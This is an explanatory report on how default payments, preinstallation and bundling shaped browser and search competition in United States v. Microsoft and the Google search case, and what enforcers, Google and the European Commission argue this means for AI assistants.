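# Default deals and bundling in browsers and search, and what they suggest about AI assistants

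## How browsers, search engines and AI assistants reach their users

A default is the product that a phone, computer or program uses unless the user changes a setting. Software companies have competed for defaults since the 1990s, when Microsoft shipped its web browser with Windows. Google later paid Apple, phone makers and wireless carriers billions of dollars to make its search engine the default. American courts found that both companies' methods broke antitrust law, though Google's case is still on appeal.

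AI assistants now compete for the same places as browsers and search engines. Here, an AI assistant is a conversational product built on a generative AI model, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Copilot, that answers questions or carries out tasks. Whether the browser and search cases are a good guide to these products depends on how software reaches users, who pays for that, and which parts of it the law restricts.

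### One query, from home screen to advertiser

An access point is a place where a user can start a query. On a new Samsung phone bought from a wireless carrier, for example, access points might include the Google Search widget, which is a search box on the home screen, and Chrome, Google's browser, which sits in the row of icons along the bottom and has an address bar that also takes queries. A wake word (a spoken phrase that opens an assistant) is another access point, and the number keeps growing. In *United States v. Google LLC*, the ruling on what Google must change, trial judge Amit Mehta (2025) added the Gemini app to the list, along with Google Lens, which searches from a camera image, and Circle to Search, which looks up whatever the user circles on the screen.

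She picked none of these, because Samsung, the carrier and Google had settled the layout before she opened the box. A distributor is a company that controls access points and can put another firm's product there. Samsung is one, as are wireless carriers and independent browser developers such as Mozilla, which makes Firefox. Apple is a distributor through both the iPhone and its Safari browser.

The contracts behind such a layout can be very detailed. PPC Land's *google must disclose ad auction changes in transparency ruling* describes, from the court record, an agreement between Google and Samsung that covered only the United States and set payments for each access point and device. Samsung could decide for each device whether to meet the conditions for payment. The paid positions included the search widget on the main home screen and Chrome in the "hot seat", the dock at the bottom. The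 payment percentages remain confidential.

Now she types "running shoes". The widget sends her words to Google's general search engine, a service that, like Bing, answers queries on any subject from an index of the web. Google finds matching pages while it auctions advertising space on the results page. The search costs her no money, but the shoe shop that wins the auction owes Google if she clicks its ad. Suppose she clicks, the shop owes $2, and Google has promised the distributor 20 percent (both numbers are invented). Google collects $2, pays 40 cents to Samsung or the carrier, and keeps $1.60. The 40 cents is the revenue share, the part of search advertising income that a search engine pays to the distributor that sent the query.

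Google learns what a user types and which result she clicks. Mehta found that it uses such data throughout the process, from crawling web pages to ranking results. The industry calls this stock of queries and clicks "scale". An access point therefore brings a search engine income now and data it can use to improve its product later, which helps explain why a small area of screen can be worth so much.

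A query to an assistant begins in much the same way, with an icon, a button or a wake word, and Google preloads its Gemini assistant on certain Android phones. The revenue can come from a different source, however. Many assistants sell subscriptions, and the court record includes an agreement for Motorola to promote Google One AI Premium, a paid plan that included Gemini. Some people reach generative AI without opening an assistant. Since 2024, Google has placed AI Overviews, summaries written by a model, on its ordinary results pages.

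### Four routes to a user

Paying for a default is the route that has drawn the most attention lately. In the standard example, Apple chooses the default search engine for Safari's address bar, and Google pays Apple a share of the advertising income from searches made there. The payment makes Google the initial choice, but iPhone owners can switch to another search engine in the settings. Payments also tend to extend to new ways to search as they appear. PPC Land notes that in August 2024, Google agreed to share revenue with Apple for bringing Lens to Apple's devices.

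Preinstalling an app, which means putting it on a device before sale, steers users less strongly than making it the default, though people often confuse the two. A preinstalled app can stay on a phone for years without the owner ever sending it a query. Perplexity, which makes an AI search product, arranged for Motorola to preload its app on new phones, but owners would have to look for it. Mehta recorded that the app would not be on the home screen and that no wake word would open it.

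Tying, or bundling, means supplying one product only to those who also take another. A supplier can use it to get the second product placed without paying for the placement. Google's licences for Android phones worked this way. *District Court Holds That Google Unlawfully Monopolizes Online Search*, a Congressional Research Service summary for members of Congress, reports that manufacturers had to preload Google Search and Chrome if they wanted the Google Play Store, where Android users get most of their apps. It adds that Chrome sends queries to Google by default. Mehta's 2025 order forbids Google from imposing that preloading condition.

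A company that owns a platform can build its product in without a contract. Apple puts Safari on every iPhone, and Microsoft puts its Edge browser in Windows. This is harder to distinguish from tying when other firms make the hardware. In the 1990s, Microsoft built Internet Explorer into Windows and also imposed conditions on PC makers that licensed Windows, and the courts had to deal with both in one case. Gemini on Android raises a similar difficulty because Google owns the operating system while Samsung or Motorola sells the phone.

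Other products reach people who go looking for them. Windows comes with Edge, so most people who use Chrome on a Windows PC downloaded it themselves. OpenAI owns no phone operating system, and its ChatGPT became widely known as a website and an app that people sought out.

A popular product may well reach its users by several of these routes at once. Google pays to be the default search engine in Safari, but many iPhone owners would choose it from a list anyway. Usage figures alone therefore cannot show how much of its use is due to the default, and much of the disagreement over the Google case stems from that uncertainty.

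### When placement shuts others out

Deals of this kind matter more to rivals when the distributor also agrees to exclude them. Exclusive dealing is an agreement that, in its terms or in practice, keeps a distributor or customer from dealing with the supplier's rivals. According to the Congressional Research Service, some of Google's revenue-share contracts with phone makers and carriers prohibited them from preinstalling or promoting alternative search engines. A contract can have the same effect without such a clause, for instance if the distributor loses the whole payment once it gives one access point to a rival.

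Lawyers measure the reach of these agreements as foreclosure, the share of a market's sales or distribution that the agreements close to rivals. In the Google case, Judge Mehta found that the access points covered by the challenged contracts accounted for roughly half of all search queries in the United States. For about one query in two, therefore, rivals could not compete to be the default while the contract ran. Many of those users would have stayed with Google even without the contracts, so the figure does not show how much of the market rivals would have won.

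### What the law forbids

The main American statute is the Sherman Act of 1890. Section 1 covers agreements between separate companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Exclusive contracts and ties can both fall under it, but neither is illegal in itself. For example, a café that buys all its beans from one roaster has an exclusive deal that harms nobody. Judges consider how much of the market the agreement closes to competitors, how long it lasts, and the business reasons for it. For a tie, they also ask whether the two products are separate and whether the seller has power over buyers of the first product.

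Section 2 covers monopolization, and a company can violate it alone. The government has to prove that the company has monopoly power and that it gained or kept that power by excluding rivals. A huge market share is therefore legal if the firm won it with a better product or by luck. Punishing firms for winning would discourage them from competing. Google told the court that it already handled 80 percent of search queries before the period at issue. The finding against it concerns the years that followed. The offence is called monopoly maintenance, which means keeping a monopoly by excluding rivals.

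Judge Mehta described Google's search engine as the best in the industry but still found that its exclusive contracts contributed significantly to keeping its monopoly. On appeal, Google replied that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" (quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). The parties accept that principle but dispute whether paying for a default counts as competition on the merits.

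Sections 1 and 2 apply differently to the four routes. Payments and licence conditions involve a contract with another company, so both sections can apply. When Apple installs its own browser on its own phone, there is no second party, so only section 2 can apply, and American judges are wary of telling companies how to design products. Neither section gives an enforcer grounds to challenge a download that the user chose.

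European law follows a similar principle. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows a company to be dominant but prohibits it from abusing that position, for example by tying. The US and EU systems differ more in procedure. The US Justice Department must persuade a judge, who can then order the company to change its conduct. The European Commission investigates, decides and imposes any fine itself, and the company can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

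Both systems work after the event. An enforcer has to show what a particular company did and what harm it caused or was likely to cause, which takes years, and the market changes in the meantime. In the Google case, Mehta noted that no witness at the 2023 trial testified that generative AI was a near-term threat to search engines, while the first witness at the 2025 remedies hearing focused on it.

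The case is still on appeal. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reported in July that enforcers want the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but reverse the decision that lets Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others. Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* quotes state enforcers' argument that Google would otherwise stay "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct." According to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*, the Justice Department and Google jointly asked for oral argument as soon as December 9, 2026, which is more than six years after the government sued.

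The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) instead sets duties in advance. The Commission designates very large platforms as gatekeepers, mainly based on their revenue or market value and their number of users. Gatekeepers must then follow a list of duties, whether or not anyone has proved harm. For example, they must let users change certain defaults easily, and they may not rank their own services above rivals' in search results. The Commission can fine a gatekeeper that breaks a duty up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover. Setting duties in advance avoids years of argument about market shares and effects, but it meant lawmakers had to guess which services would matter. The DMA came into force in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. The law's list of services includes "virtual assistants", a phrase its drafters wrote with products like Siri and Alexa in mind.

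### Main events, 1998 to 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 1998 | The US Justice Department and a group of states sue Microsoft over Windows and Internet Explorer. |
| June 2000 | The trial judge orders Microsoft to split in two. |
| June 2001 | An appeals court upholds the finding of monopoly maintenance against Microsoft and cancels the split. |
| November 2002 | The trial court approves most of a settlement between Microsoft and the Justice Department. |
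| March 2004 | The European Commission fines Microsoft €497 million, partly for tying its media player to Windows. |
| September 2008 | Google releases Chrome. |
| December 2009 | Microsoft commits to showing Windows users in Europe a screen with a choice of browsers. |
| March 2013 | The Commission fines Microsoft €561 million for failing to show that screen to millions of users. |
| June 2017 | The Commission fines Google €2.4 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results. |
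| July 2018 | The Commission fines Google €4.3 billion over its Android contracts. |
| March 2019 | Google announces a choice of browsers and search engines for Android users in Europe. |
| October 2020 | The US Justice Department and eleven states sue Google over search. |
| November 2022 | The DMA enters into force. |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT. |
| September 2023 | The Commission designates the first six gatekeepers under the DMA. |
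| September 2023 | The US trial against Google begins. |
| March 2024 | The first gatekeepers' duties under the DMA take effect. |
| August 2024 | Judge Mehta rules that Google illegally maintained its search monopoly. |
| December 2024 | Apple connects ChatGPT to Siri. |
| September 2025 | Judge Mehta bars exclusive contracts for Google's search, browser and assistant products but allows payments for placement. |
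| December 2025 | The Commission opens an investigation of Meta's rules for AI assistants on WhatsApp. |
| January 2026 | Apple and Google announce that Gemini models will support a new version of Siri. |
| Early 2026 | Google and the US government both appeal. |
| July 2026 | Enforcers urge the appeals court to stop Google's revenue sharing. |
| October 2026 | Google urges the appeals court to overturn the monopoly ruling. |
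| December 9, 2026 | Earliest date that the two sides requested for oral argument. |

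## Three views of what the history shows

Enforcers, companies and scholars have drawn three main lessons from this history. The US Justice Department and its allies conclude that a company can lock in its dominance by controlling distribution, and they expect the same to happen with AI assistants. Google and its defenders conclude that phone makers, browser developers and users choose the best product, and that a better product will reach users even without being the default, as ChatGPT did. The European Commission has acted on the view that owning the phone's operating system or the app people already use matters more than paying for placement.

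Suppose a startup builds an assistant that most people would prefer to Gemini if they tried both, and wants to reach Android users. The Justice Department would expect Google to outbid the startup for the best access points. Google would expect the startup to do well, because anyone can download its app and phone makers will want to carry a popular product. The Commission would focus on what happens after the download, when Android might let Gemini, but not the startup's assistant, answer to a spoken phrase and act inside other apps.

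### Control of distribution locks in dominance

The U.S. Department of Justice gave the fullest version of this argument in October, in its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026). It begins with habit, arguing that few people type in a search engine's address. Most use the search box already in front of them and rarely change the default, although they could. Many do not know that there is a default. Being preloaded as the default is therefore by far the most efficient way for a search engine to reach people, and a rival without that position has to persuade them one at a time.

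Scale also matters, because the engine with more queries and clicks gives better results. Better results attract more users, more users bring in more advertising money, and that money pays for the next round of defaults. A rival with too few queries cannot improve, and its worse product earns too little to bid for defaults. By 2021 Google was paying distributors $26.3 billion a year, almost four times its other search costs combined.

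The government lawyers add that the contracts discouraged other companies from entering the market. Investors came to regard search as a "no fly zone". Apple had less reason to build its own search engine because it was collecting a share of Google's revenue.

The enforcers answer the objection that Google simply has the best search engine by arguing that its quality is partly a result of the contracts. If Apple compares Google with Bing after ten years of exclusive deals, it is comparing a product that had the data with one that did not, so its preference cannot show that the deals were harmless. The enforcers also argue that having the best product does not entitle a monopolist to "hobble its rivals" with exclusionary conditions.

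Cristian Santesteban, a consultant who has worked for a client opposed to Google in traditional search, applies this chain to answers written by AI. To recommend a good restaurant nearby or give today's price of a flight, a language model needs a fresh index of the web and a system for ranking what it finds, and the AI companies generally lack anything on Google's scale. A provider also learns more from a conversation than from a click, because the follow-up questions show whether the answer was useful. Whoever holds the default entry points collects most of those conversations. If Santesteban is right, defaults could matter more for AI answers than they did for traditional search.

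In a 2026 article for ProMarket, Ramzanali and Thayer argue that Google's search monopoly financed the technology that was supposed to constrain it. Profits from search let Google hire many of the leading researchers in deep learning and, in 2014, buy the AI company DeepMind for $650 million. Google could also offer its AI immediately to people who already used its products. ChatGPT spread by word of mouth, whereas Google placed AI Overviews above its own search results, and by May 2026 they appeared on more than 43 percent of searches. Google also built Gemini into Gmail, Maps, Drive and Photos. ChatGPT reached a billion monthly users in early August 2026, and Google announced the same figure for Gemini five days later.

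Joel Thayer, a Washington lawyer, and Asad Ramzanali, who directs AI policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, also made this argument to the appeals court that month, according to PPC Land's *Google faces bipartisan brief urging tougher remedy*. The American Economic Liberties Project, the advocacy group that published *Gemini's Rapid Rise Proves Google Antitrust Remedies Must Be Strengthened*, told the same court that "Google's GSE [general search engine] monopoly disciplines GenAI". The trial judge had hoped that generative AI would discipline Google's search monopoly.

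In *US Court's Remedies Not Enough Given Google Can Continue to Pay*, the economist Sumit Sharma (2025) doubts that a sufficiently good AI product could break the loop by itself. He cites two examples from Judge Mehta's opinion. Microsoft added AI to Bing and believed it had closed the quality gap on desktop computers, yet no new distributor made Bing its default. Neeva, a startup that built its search engine on AI, left the market because it could not compete without more distribution. Google can spend its search profits on defaults for both search and AI. Sharma adds that limiting the contracts to one year changes little if the same company wins the auction every year.

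Those who hold this view saw the pattern again in January 2026, when Apple agreed to build the new Siri on Gemini. Madhavi Singh of Yale Law School, in Bloomberg Government's *Google–Apple Gemini Deal Underscores Tech's Antitrust Catch-22* (2026), accepts that the deal is apparently not exclusive, but says that iPhone owners were always free to use other search engines too. They could at least change the search engine in Safari, while it is unclear whether they will be able to change the model inside Siri. Singh concedes that most people still reach AI through separate apps or browsers, so Siri is not yet the gateway that Safari was.

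Those who hold this view all want action before the market for assistants settles, but they differ on how much. The U.S. Department of Justice asks the appeals court to send the payment ban back to Judge Mehta, arguing that he rejected it without first deciding whether competition could recover without it. State enforcers want the ban itself, Law360 reported. The department also wants AI companies to keep their right to Google's search data and results, and warns that the "window of opportunity" AI has opened may close if Google can continue buying defaults.

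Ramzanali and Thayer would go further and break up Google by separating off either search or some of its other products. In *Pay for Half*, Alissa Cooper of KGI (a Georgetown University institute) and several economists and competition experts make a milder proposal. They would cap Google's payments so that at least half of the market stays open to rivals, including AI companies, while distributors keep some of their income.

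Sharma has become somewhat more hopeful. In *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*, Sharma (2026) still expects Google to win the defaults but thinks access to Google's data and results could support a range of smaller companies, such as privacy-focused or subscription search engines. That depends on fresh data, flexible licences and prices based on cost. A competitor of Google in AI and search helped fund the research behind the article.

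### The best product wins the default

Google argues that the browser makers made the choice. Apple and Mozilla each decided to ship their browsers with one default search engine, and each picked Google. Google says that it did not impose that design and merely made the best offer to be the default. A better search engine also earned browser makers more money, because people search more with an engine they like, which produces more advertising revenue to share.

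Both companies' testimony supports this account. Eddy Cue, a senior Apple executive, said that no price Microsoft could have offered would have made Bing the better choice, although Microsoft had offered Apple all of the resulting advertising revenue. Mozilla made Yahoo the default in Firefox in 2014 but later went back to Google after users left. In *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case*, Lee-Anne Mulholland (2026), Google's vice president for regulatory affairs, says that people use Google "because they want to, not because they're forced to".

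Google also argues that people change or bypass a default when they dislike what they get. On Windows, where Microsoft's Edge browser uses Bing by default, Google still handles 80 percent of searches, largely because people download Chrome. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people accept whatever default they are given.

Google therefore argues that the law lets a company beat its rivals by making a customer a better offer, but does not let it stop the customer from accepting a better offer from someone else. Google says that it only made better offers, and that the trial court never found a browser developer that would have preferred a different default.

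A group of law and economics scholars supports Google on a narrower point about measurement. In the International Center for Law & Economics' *Amicus Brief*, they argue that the court should have measured foreclosure by comparing the actual market with one that had no such contracts, instead of counting the queries that the contracts covered. Suppose, for illustration, that contracts cover 50 of every 100 searches, and that 45 of those 50 would have gone to Google anyway. The contracts then keep five of every 100 searches from rivals, so counting all 50 overstates the effect tenfold.

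ChatGPT is this side's best example. OpenAI launched it without a phone, an operating system or a default, and it still reached a billion people a month. Google told the appeals court that generative AI products have succeeded without its data, and that their makers have raised plenty of capital and won their own distribution deals. By the 2025 remedies hearing, OpenAI was reporting a share of about 85 percent among such products. That figure is out of date now that Gemini also has a billion monthly users, but a newcomer still became the leader while Google held nearly every valuable search default.

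The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, argues in *Google avoids court-ordered breakup as AI revitalizes competition* that innovation, rather than court intervention, is why Google now faces strong competition. The foundation expects such disruption regularly, since technology markets change faster than courts can decide cases. It accepts that AI applications are not full substitutes for search engines, but says they have created new ways to compete.

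On this view, a phone maker should be free to sell the best place for an AI assistant to the highest bidder, and a startup that loses can go directly to users, as OpenAI did. Google would accept some limits. It proposed that any ban on its exclusive terms also cover its generative AI products. But it wants the appeals court to cancel its duty to share search data and results, especially with AI companies. It says its contracts could not have harmed those companies because their products did not exist at the time.

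Defenders of the payments also argue that the money helps fund browsers and phones. According to the Reason Foundation, Judge Mehta feared that a ban could lead to the loss of smaller browsers such as Mozilla's and make phones more expensive. A ban meant to help new search engines could then leave people with fewer browsers in which to use them.

### Ownership matters more than payment

This view comes from two orders the European Commission issued in the summer of 2026 and from statements by Teresa Ribera, its executive vice-president for competition. The Commission has not published it as a general theory.

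The reasoning starts from tasks that assistants perform and search engines did not. *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI Without Closing the Door* (Anda Bologa, 2026) gives the example of moving a meeting, for which an assistant may have to read an email, check a calendar and send a reply. Each step requires access to the user's data and tools, and on a phone the operating system controls much of that access. Without it, an icon on the home screen is worth rather little. The startup from the beginning of this section could win a place there, and even make its app the default, but still lose to an assistant with the access needed to move the meeting.

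There are few such owners, and an AI company cannot easily bypass them. Android runs on about 60 percent of smartphones in the EU, and AI companies see those devices as their main gateway, according to TechSpot's *The EU is forcing Google to give rival AI assistants the same* (2026). Ribera calls WhatsApp "a key entry point to reach consumers in Europe" (quoted in EUbusiness' *Meta must restore access to WhatsApp to AI rivals says EU*).

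Many of these owners now have their own assistants, which gives them a reason to keep others out. Until January 2026, Meta let outside assistants talk to people on WhatsApp, including ChatGPT, Perplexity and smaller ones such as Luzia and Poke (Ribera, 2026, *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*). It then closed WhatsApp to every assistant except its own, Meta AI. Meta owned the app and could change the terms without paying a distributor or signing an exclusive contract, so a ban on default payments would not have prevented this.

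The last premise is that enforcement can come too late. Hancock's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots* quotes Ribera's argument that "competition can be lost long before a final decision is adopted". Users form habits and developers build for the winner, and a correct ruling five years later cannot easily undo either. An enforcer who accepts this premise has to intervene while the outcome is still uncertain.

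The Commission has done so twice. In June it ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp for rival assistants until its investigation ends. *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (European Commission, 2026) cites an apparent breach of EU competition rules and a risk of "serious and irreparable harm" to competition. In July it used the Digital Markets Act to make Google open 11 Android features to rival AI services. *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that users will be able to call up the assistant they prefer by voice and have it act in other apps. The Commission also told Google to share anonymized search data, a policy that resembles the one the Justice Department is defending in Washington.

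Google objects to the Android order on safety grounds, warning that giving outside apps deep access to the phone gets around protections in the hardware. Bologa, who favours opening phones to rivals, takes this seriously. A company that profits from a closed system has a motive to call openness dangerous, but the danger may still be real. Regulators should therefore test each claim, accept that Google may be right about some, and examine the safeguards Google applies to its own assistant.

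Mihir Kshirsagar (2026), in *Apple-Google AI Deal Brings Competition Policy Questions Into Sharper Focus*, argued for part of the Commission's position several months before it issued these orders. Kshirsagar is a former antitrust litigator who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton. Google pays Apple about $20 billion a year to be the default in Safari, which he regards as a payment not to compete. Apple reportedly pays Google about $1 billion a year for Gemini, which he regards as a fee for a service. The low price may mean that AI models are becoming a commodity, which Apple could have bought from any of several suppliers. In that case the profits will go to whoever controls the interface, the distribution and the user's data, and competition policy should concentrate there. The Commission's two orders target those layers.

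Kshirsagar leaves open whether that is what happened. Apple may have bought Gemini because it could not build anything as good, and if a company with Apple's money and devices cannot do it, few startups will. In that case he would want stronger measures, such as compulsory data sharing or common technical standards that let products work together. Models may also be interchangeable but available from only three groups of companies, in which case he would consider separating the model business from the cloud business. To tell these situations apart, he suggests watching whether large customers change models because of price or ability.

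Like the US enforcers, he expects the barriers in search, including defaults and data, to return in AI. But his comparison weakens an example from two of the enforcers' allies, Ramzanali and Thayer. They present the Siri deal as Google buying distribution again, although on the reported terms Apple is paying Google. They could still be right if Google set a low price to get Gemini onto iPhones, since a discount can serve the same purpose as a payment, but the reported figures alone don't show whether it did.

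### The questions that divide them

Part of the dispute is over when placement becomes illegal. Google says that a court must first find that a deal interfered with customers' ability to choose a better offer before asking whether it helped to preserve a monopoly. Google argues that Judge Mehta skipped the first step and asked only whether the contracts looked capable of preserving the monopoly, a test that a superior product would also fail. The U.S. Department of Justice replies that he also found that long contracts closed off the most efficient route to users, a practice the appeals court had already condemned in the Microsoft case. The European Commission can avoid some of this argument because duties under the Digital Markets Act apply without proof of harm.

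They also disagree about how strongly defaults keep people from switching. Defaults probably keep some people from switching, but not everyone. Bing is the default on Windows but doesn't have most of the searches there, and Google would have had little reason to spend $26.3 billion on defaults in a year if they had no effect. The important questions are how many people stay with a default, on which devices, and for how long. Santesteban suggests looking at cases where a default changes, counting how many people move with it, and checking later whether they have moved back.

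The argument over payment is harder to settle with data. Everyone accepts that Google can afford to pay more than its rivals. Google says this is because its product earns more from each search, while the Justice Department says it is partly because of the monopoly, and the same revenue could reflect both. Santesteban proposes converting each deal into a cost per user or per session, so that a court could see whether an independent company could afford to match it. That would show whether rivals are priced out, but not whether they deserve to be, which depends on why Google's searches earn so much.

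Singh and the Reason Foundation draw different conclusions about whether remedies work, but they agree that courts move more slowly than technology. The foundation sees this as a reason to rely less on antitrust. Singh calls it a catch-22, in which enforcers cannot prove harm before a market tips toward one company and cannot repair it afterwards. The Commission's answer is to act early, when it knows less about who would have won. If the invented startup's assistant would have failed anyway, an early order gives it access that it cannot use and creates security risks for everyone else.

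A final question is whether assistants resemble search engines closely enough for this history to apply. Singh considers the objection that a model is just a component, like a camera lens, which nobody expects a phone buyer to choose. Singh replies that models shape what people read and create, so they should be treated more like an operating system or an app store. Whether the history applies may also depend on the task. An assistant that recommends running shoes from an index of the web needs much the same data as a search engine and may earn money in the same way, so the enforcers' argument about scale could apply almost unchanged. But an assistant that moves a meeting needs permission to open the user's calendar, which ten years of search queries do not provide.

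## When bundling a browser broke the law: United States v. Microsoft

The Justice Department's argument that Google closed off the most efficient route to users comes from the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation* (2001). The same court will decide Google's appeal, so the details of the ruling matter. The court found Microsoft liable for monopoly maintenance because its contracts, threats and design choices had kept a rival browser away from users and so protected Windows. It never decided whether bundling a browser with an operating system was an illegal tie, though people often remember the ruling as a ban on that bundling.

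### Why a browser threatened Windows

In the late 1990s, Windows had more than 95 percent of the market for operating systems on PCs with Intel-compatible chips. Much of its protection from competitors came from the software other companies wrote for it. People wanted the operating system with the most programs, and developers wrote programs for the one with the most users. Windows had more than 70,000 applications, while IBM's OS/2 had about 2,500 at its peak. A competitor could have built a better operating system and still failed because too few programs ran on it. The trial court called this the "applications barrier to entry".

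A program does much of its work by calling functions in the operating system through application programming interfaces (APIs). For example, one Windows API draws a box on the screen, so developers don't have to write that code themselves. Each operating system has different APIs, so a developer who wants to sell a Windows program to Mac owners must first rewrite parts of it, which is slow and expensive.

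Netscape's browser, Navigator, had its own APIs and ran on more than 15 operating systems. An accounting program that called only on Navigator's APIs would run on any computer that had Navigator, whether a Windows PC or a Mac. With enough programs like that, buyers could choose an operating system on price and quality alone. Navigator could spread without replacing Windows, since people installed it on their Windows PCs to use the web. It also included Java, a programming language and set of tools that Sun Microsystems had designed for software that runs on any system. Engineers call products like Navigator and Java "middleware".

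In May 1995, five months after Navigator's release in December 1994, Bill Gates warned Microsoft executives in a memo that Netscape's strategy would "commoditize the underlying operating system". Trial judge Thomas Penfield Jackson quoted the memo in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Findings of Fact*, issued in November 1999. In June 1995, Microsoft proposed that Netscape build its Windows 95 browser on Microsoft's APIs and leave that layer of software to Microsoft. Netscape declined. Microsoft then waited until late October to provide technical information that Netscape needed, and Netscape missed most of the holiday selling season.

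The threat was still distant. Windows 98 had nearly 10,000 APIs, whereas Navigator and Java had fewer than 1,000 between them, too few to support a full-featured word processor or spreadsheet. Jackson thought middleware would take several years to put any pressure on the price of Windows.

### How the court told exclusion from competition

A monopolist that improves its product also takes customers from rivals, so the D.C. Circuit needed a way to tell improvement from exclusion. Its test has four steps:

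1. The government must show that the conduct harmed the competitive process and thereby consumers. Harm to Netscape alone would not be enough.
2. The monopolist may offer a justification, for example that the conduct made its product cheaper or more attractive.
3. The government may rebut that justification.
4. If the justification survives, the government must show that the harm outweighs the benefit.

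At each step, judges look at the effect of the conduct. They consider evidence of intent only if it helps them understand the likely effect, so Microsoft's aggressive emails mattered less to the legal result than to press coverage of the case.

The court seldom had to weigh harm against benefit. For most of the conduct, Microsoft lost at the second step because it offered no justification or could not support the one it gave.

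### The conduct, piece by piece

PC makers and internet access providers controlled the two cheapest ways to get a browser to users. Netscape could also mail out disks or offer a download, but these methods cost more and gained fewer users.

Microsoft's Windows licence barred PC makers from removing the Internet Explorer icon, changing what happened when a buyer first switched on the machine, or making various other changes to the desktop. They could still add Navigator, but beginners who saw two browser icons would ring the support line to ask which to use. Because such calls were expensive, many manufacturers shipped only Internet Explorer. Before the restrictions, some manufacturers had used the first start-up to offer a list of internet providers, many of which supplied Navigator.

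Microsoft argued that its copyright in Windows entitled it to set these terms. The court compared this to claiming that nobody can be liable for what he does with his own baseball bat. It held all the restrictions illegal except the ban on PC makers automatically replacing the Windows desktop with their own interface. Microsoft also argued that Netscape had other ways to reach users. The court answered that it was enough that Microsoft had closed the cost-efficient ones.

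Microsoft's engineers had meanwhile tied the browser into Windows. They removed Internet Explorer from the Windows 98 utility for uninstalling programs and put browser code in the same files as operating system code, so that deleting those files would cripple Windows. In some circumstances, Windows 98 also opened Internet Explorer even if the user had chosen another default browser.

Courts are usually cautious about judging product design, but the D.C. Circuit condemned the first two changes because they discouraged PC makers from installing a rival browser and Microsoft gave no specific benefit for either. It did not condemn the third, because Microsoft said that features such as the Windows 98 help system needed technology that Navigator lacked, and the government did not rebut this. A company that designs its product to override a user's chosen default may therefore escape liability if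 it gives a technical reason that the plaintiff does not rebut.

Microsoft's deals with internet access providers most resemble Google's contracts. Microsoft gave these companies Internet Explorer and a kit for customizing it for free, and paid them a bounty for each customer who signed up using the browser. The trial court had condemned all of this. The D.C. Circuit reversed, holding that even a monopolist may offer an attractive price, including a negative one, as long as the price is not predatory. No one argued predatory pricing on appeal.

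The court did, however, find Microsoft's exclusive deals with internet access providers illegal. Microsoft had such deals with 14 of the 15 largest providers in North America. AOL, then one of the largest, got an icon in a folder on the Windows desktop. In return, it agreed not to promote any other browser and to supply one to no more than 15 percent of its subscribers, and only to those who asked. Microsoft's only explanation for the deals was that it wanted developers to keep writing for Windows. The court saw this as a wish to keep its monopoly, with no benefit to anyone else.

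The trial court found that Microsoft's exclusive contracts did not violate section 1 of the Sherman Act, because Netscape could still reach every user in other ways. The D.C. Circuit still held the contracts illegal under section 2, which a monopolist's exclusive contracts can violate even if they foreclose less than the 40 or 50 percent of the market that section 1 usually requires.

Microsoft pressured Apple by threatening to cancel Mac Office. Apple's business was in steep decline in 1997, and 90 percent of Mac owners who used an office suite used Microsoft's. When Apple kept Navigator as the Mac's standard browser, Gates phoned its chief executive to ask how the two companies should announce the cancellation. In August, Microsoft agreed to keep updating Mac Office for at least five years, and Apple agreed to make Internet Explorer the default and to keep rival browsers' icons off the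 desktop. The Mac's share of computers was small, but the deal still mattered because Navigator threatened Windows only if it had users on several operating systems. The court held the deal illegal.

The D.C. Circuit also found that Microsoft had broken the law by requiring dozens of software developers to make Internet Explorer their default browser, misleading developers about its Java tools, and threatening Intel to stop it from helping Sun. But the court cleared Microsoft's promotional deals with websites, because the trial judge had found too little evidence that they reduced Navigator's use. It also cleared Microsoft's own version of Java, which was incompatible with Sun's but ran programs faster.

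### What happened to Navigator's share

Navigator had most of the browser market when Microsoft began this campaign, but within three years its share had fallen to about half. The figures in the table come from the 1999 findings. AdKnowledge, an advertising company, recorded which browser people were using when its ads appeared.

| Measure | Navigator | Internet Explorer |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's estimate of all use, January 1996 | above 80% | about 5% |
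| Microsoft's estimate of all use, November 1997 | 55% | 36% |
| AdKnowledge, January 1997 | 77% | 20% |
| AdKnowledge, August 1998 | 48% | 49% |
| Microsoft's data on new users, second half of 1997 | 39% | 57% |

Microsoft's economist, Richard Schmalensee, relied on a survey in which Navigator's share held steady at about 55 percent for much of 1997. Jackson gave the survey no weight because its questions were ambiguous and many respondents had plainly misunderstood them. Microsoft had used the other estimates in its own planning.

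The reasons for the shift in browser share are harder to establish. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia accepted that Internet Explorer would have gained much less if Microsoft had not improved it so much that, by late 1996, the average user could see little difference between it and Navigator. Including it with Windows at no extra charge probably also helped. But Judge Jackson pointed out that Internet Explorer's gains accelerated months before the release of version 4.0, the first to beat Navigator in a significant number of reviews, so better quality could not account for the rise.

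That argument rules out superior quality as the explanation, but a free browser of equal quality, installed on every new PC, might have won many users without any illegal contract. Jackson replied that demand for Navigator stayed higher than demand for Internet Explorer well into 1998, and that bundling with Windows did nothing to win over access providers. He was probably right that the restrictions made a large difference, but he did not measure it. Navigator's user base also kept growing, from 15 million in the United States in 1996 to 33 million in December 1998, because many people were going online for the first time.

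In its reply to the findings, Microsoft stressed that Jackson had acknowledged benefits to consumers. Competition from Internet Explorer pushed Netscape to improve Navigator and eventually to stop charging for it. Jackson answered that Microsoft could have competed in those ways without the restrictions.

### A lenient standard for blame and a stricter one for break-up

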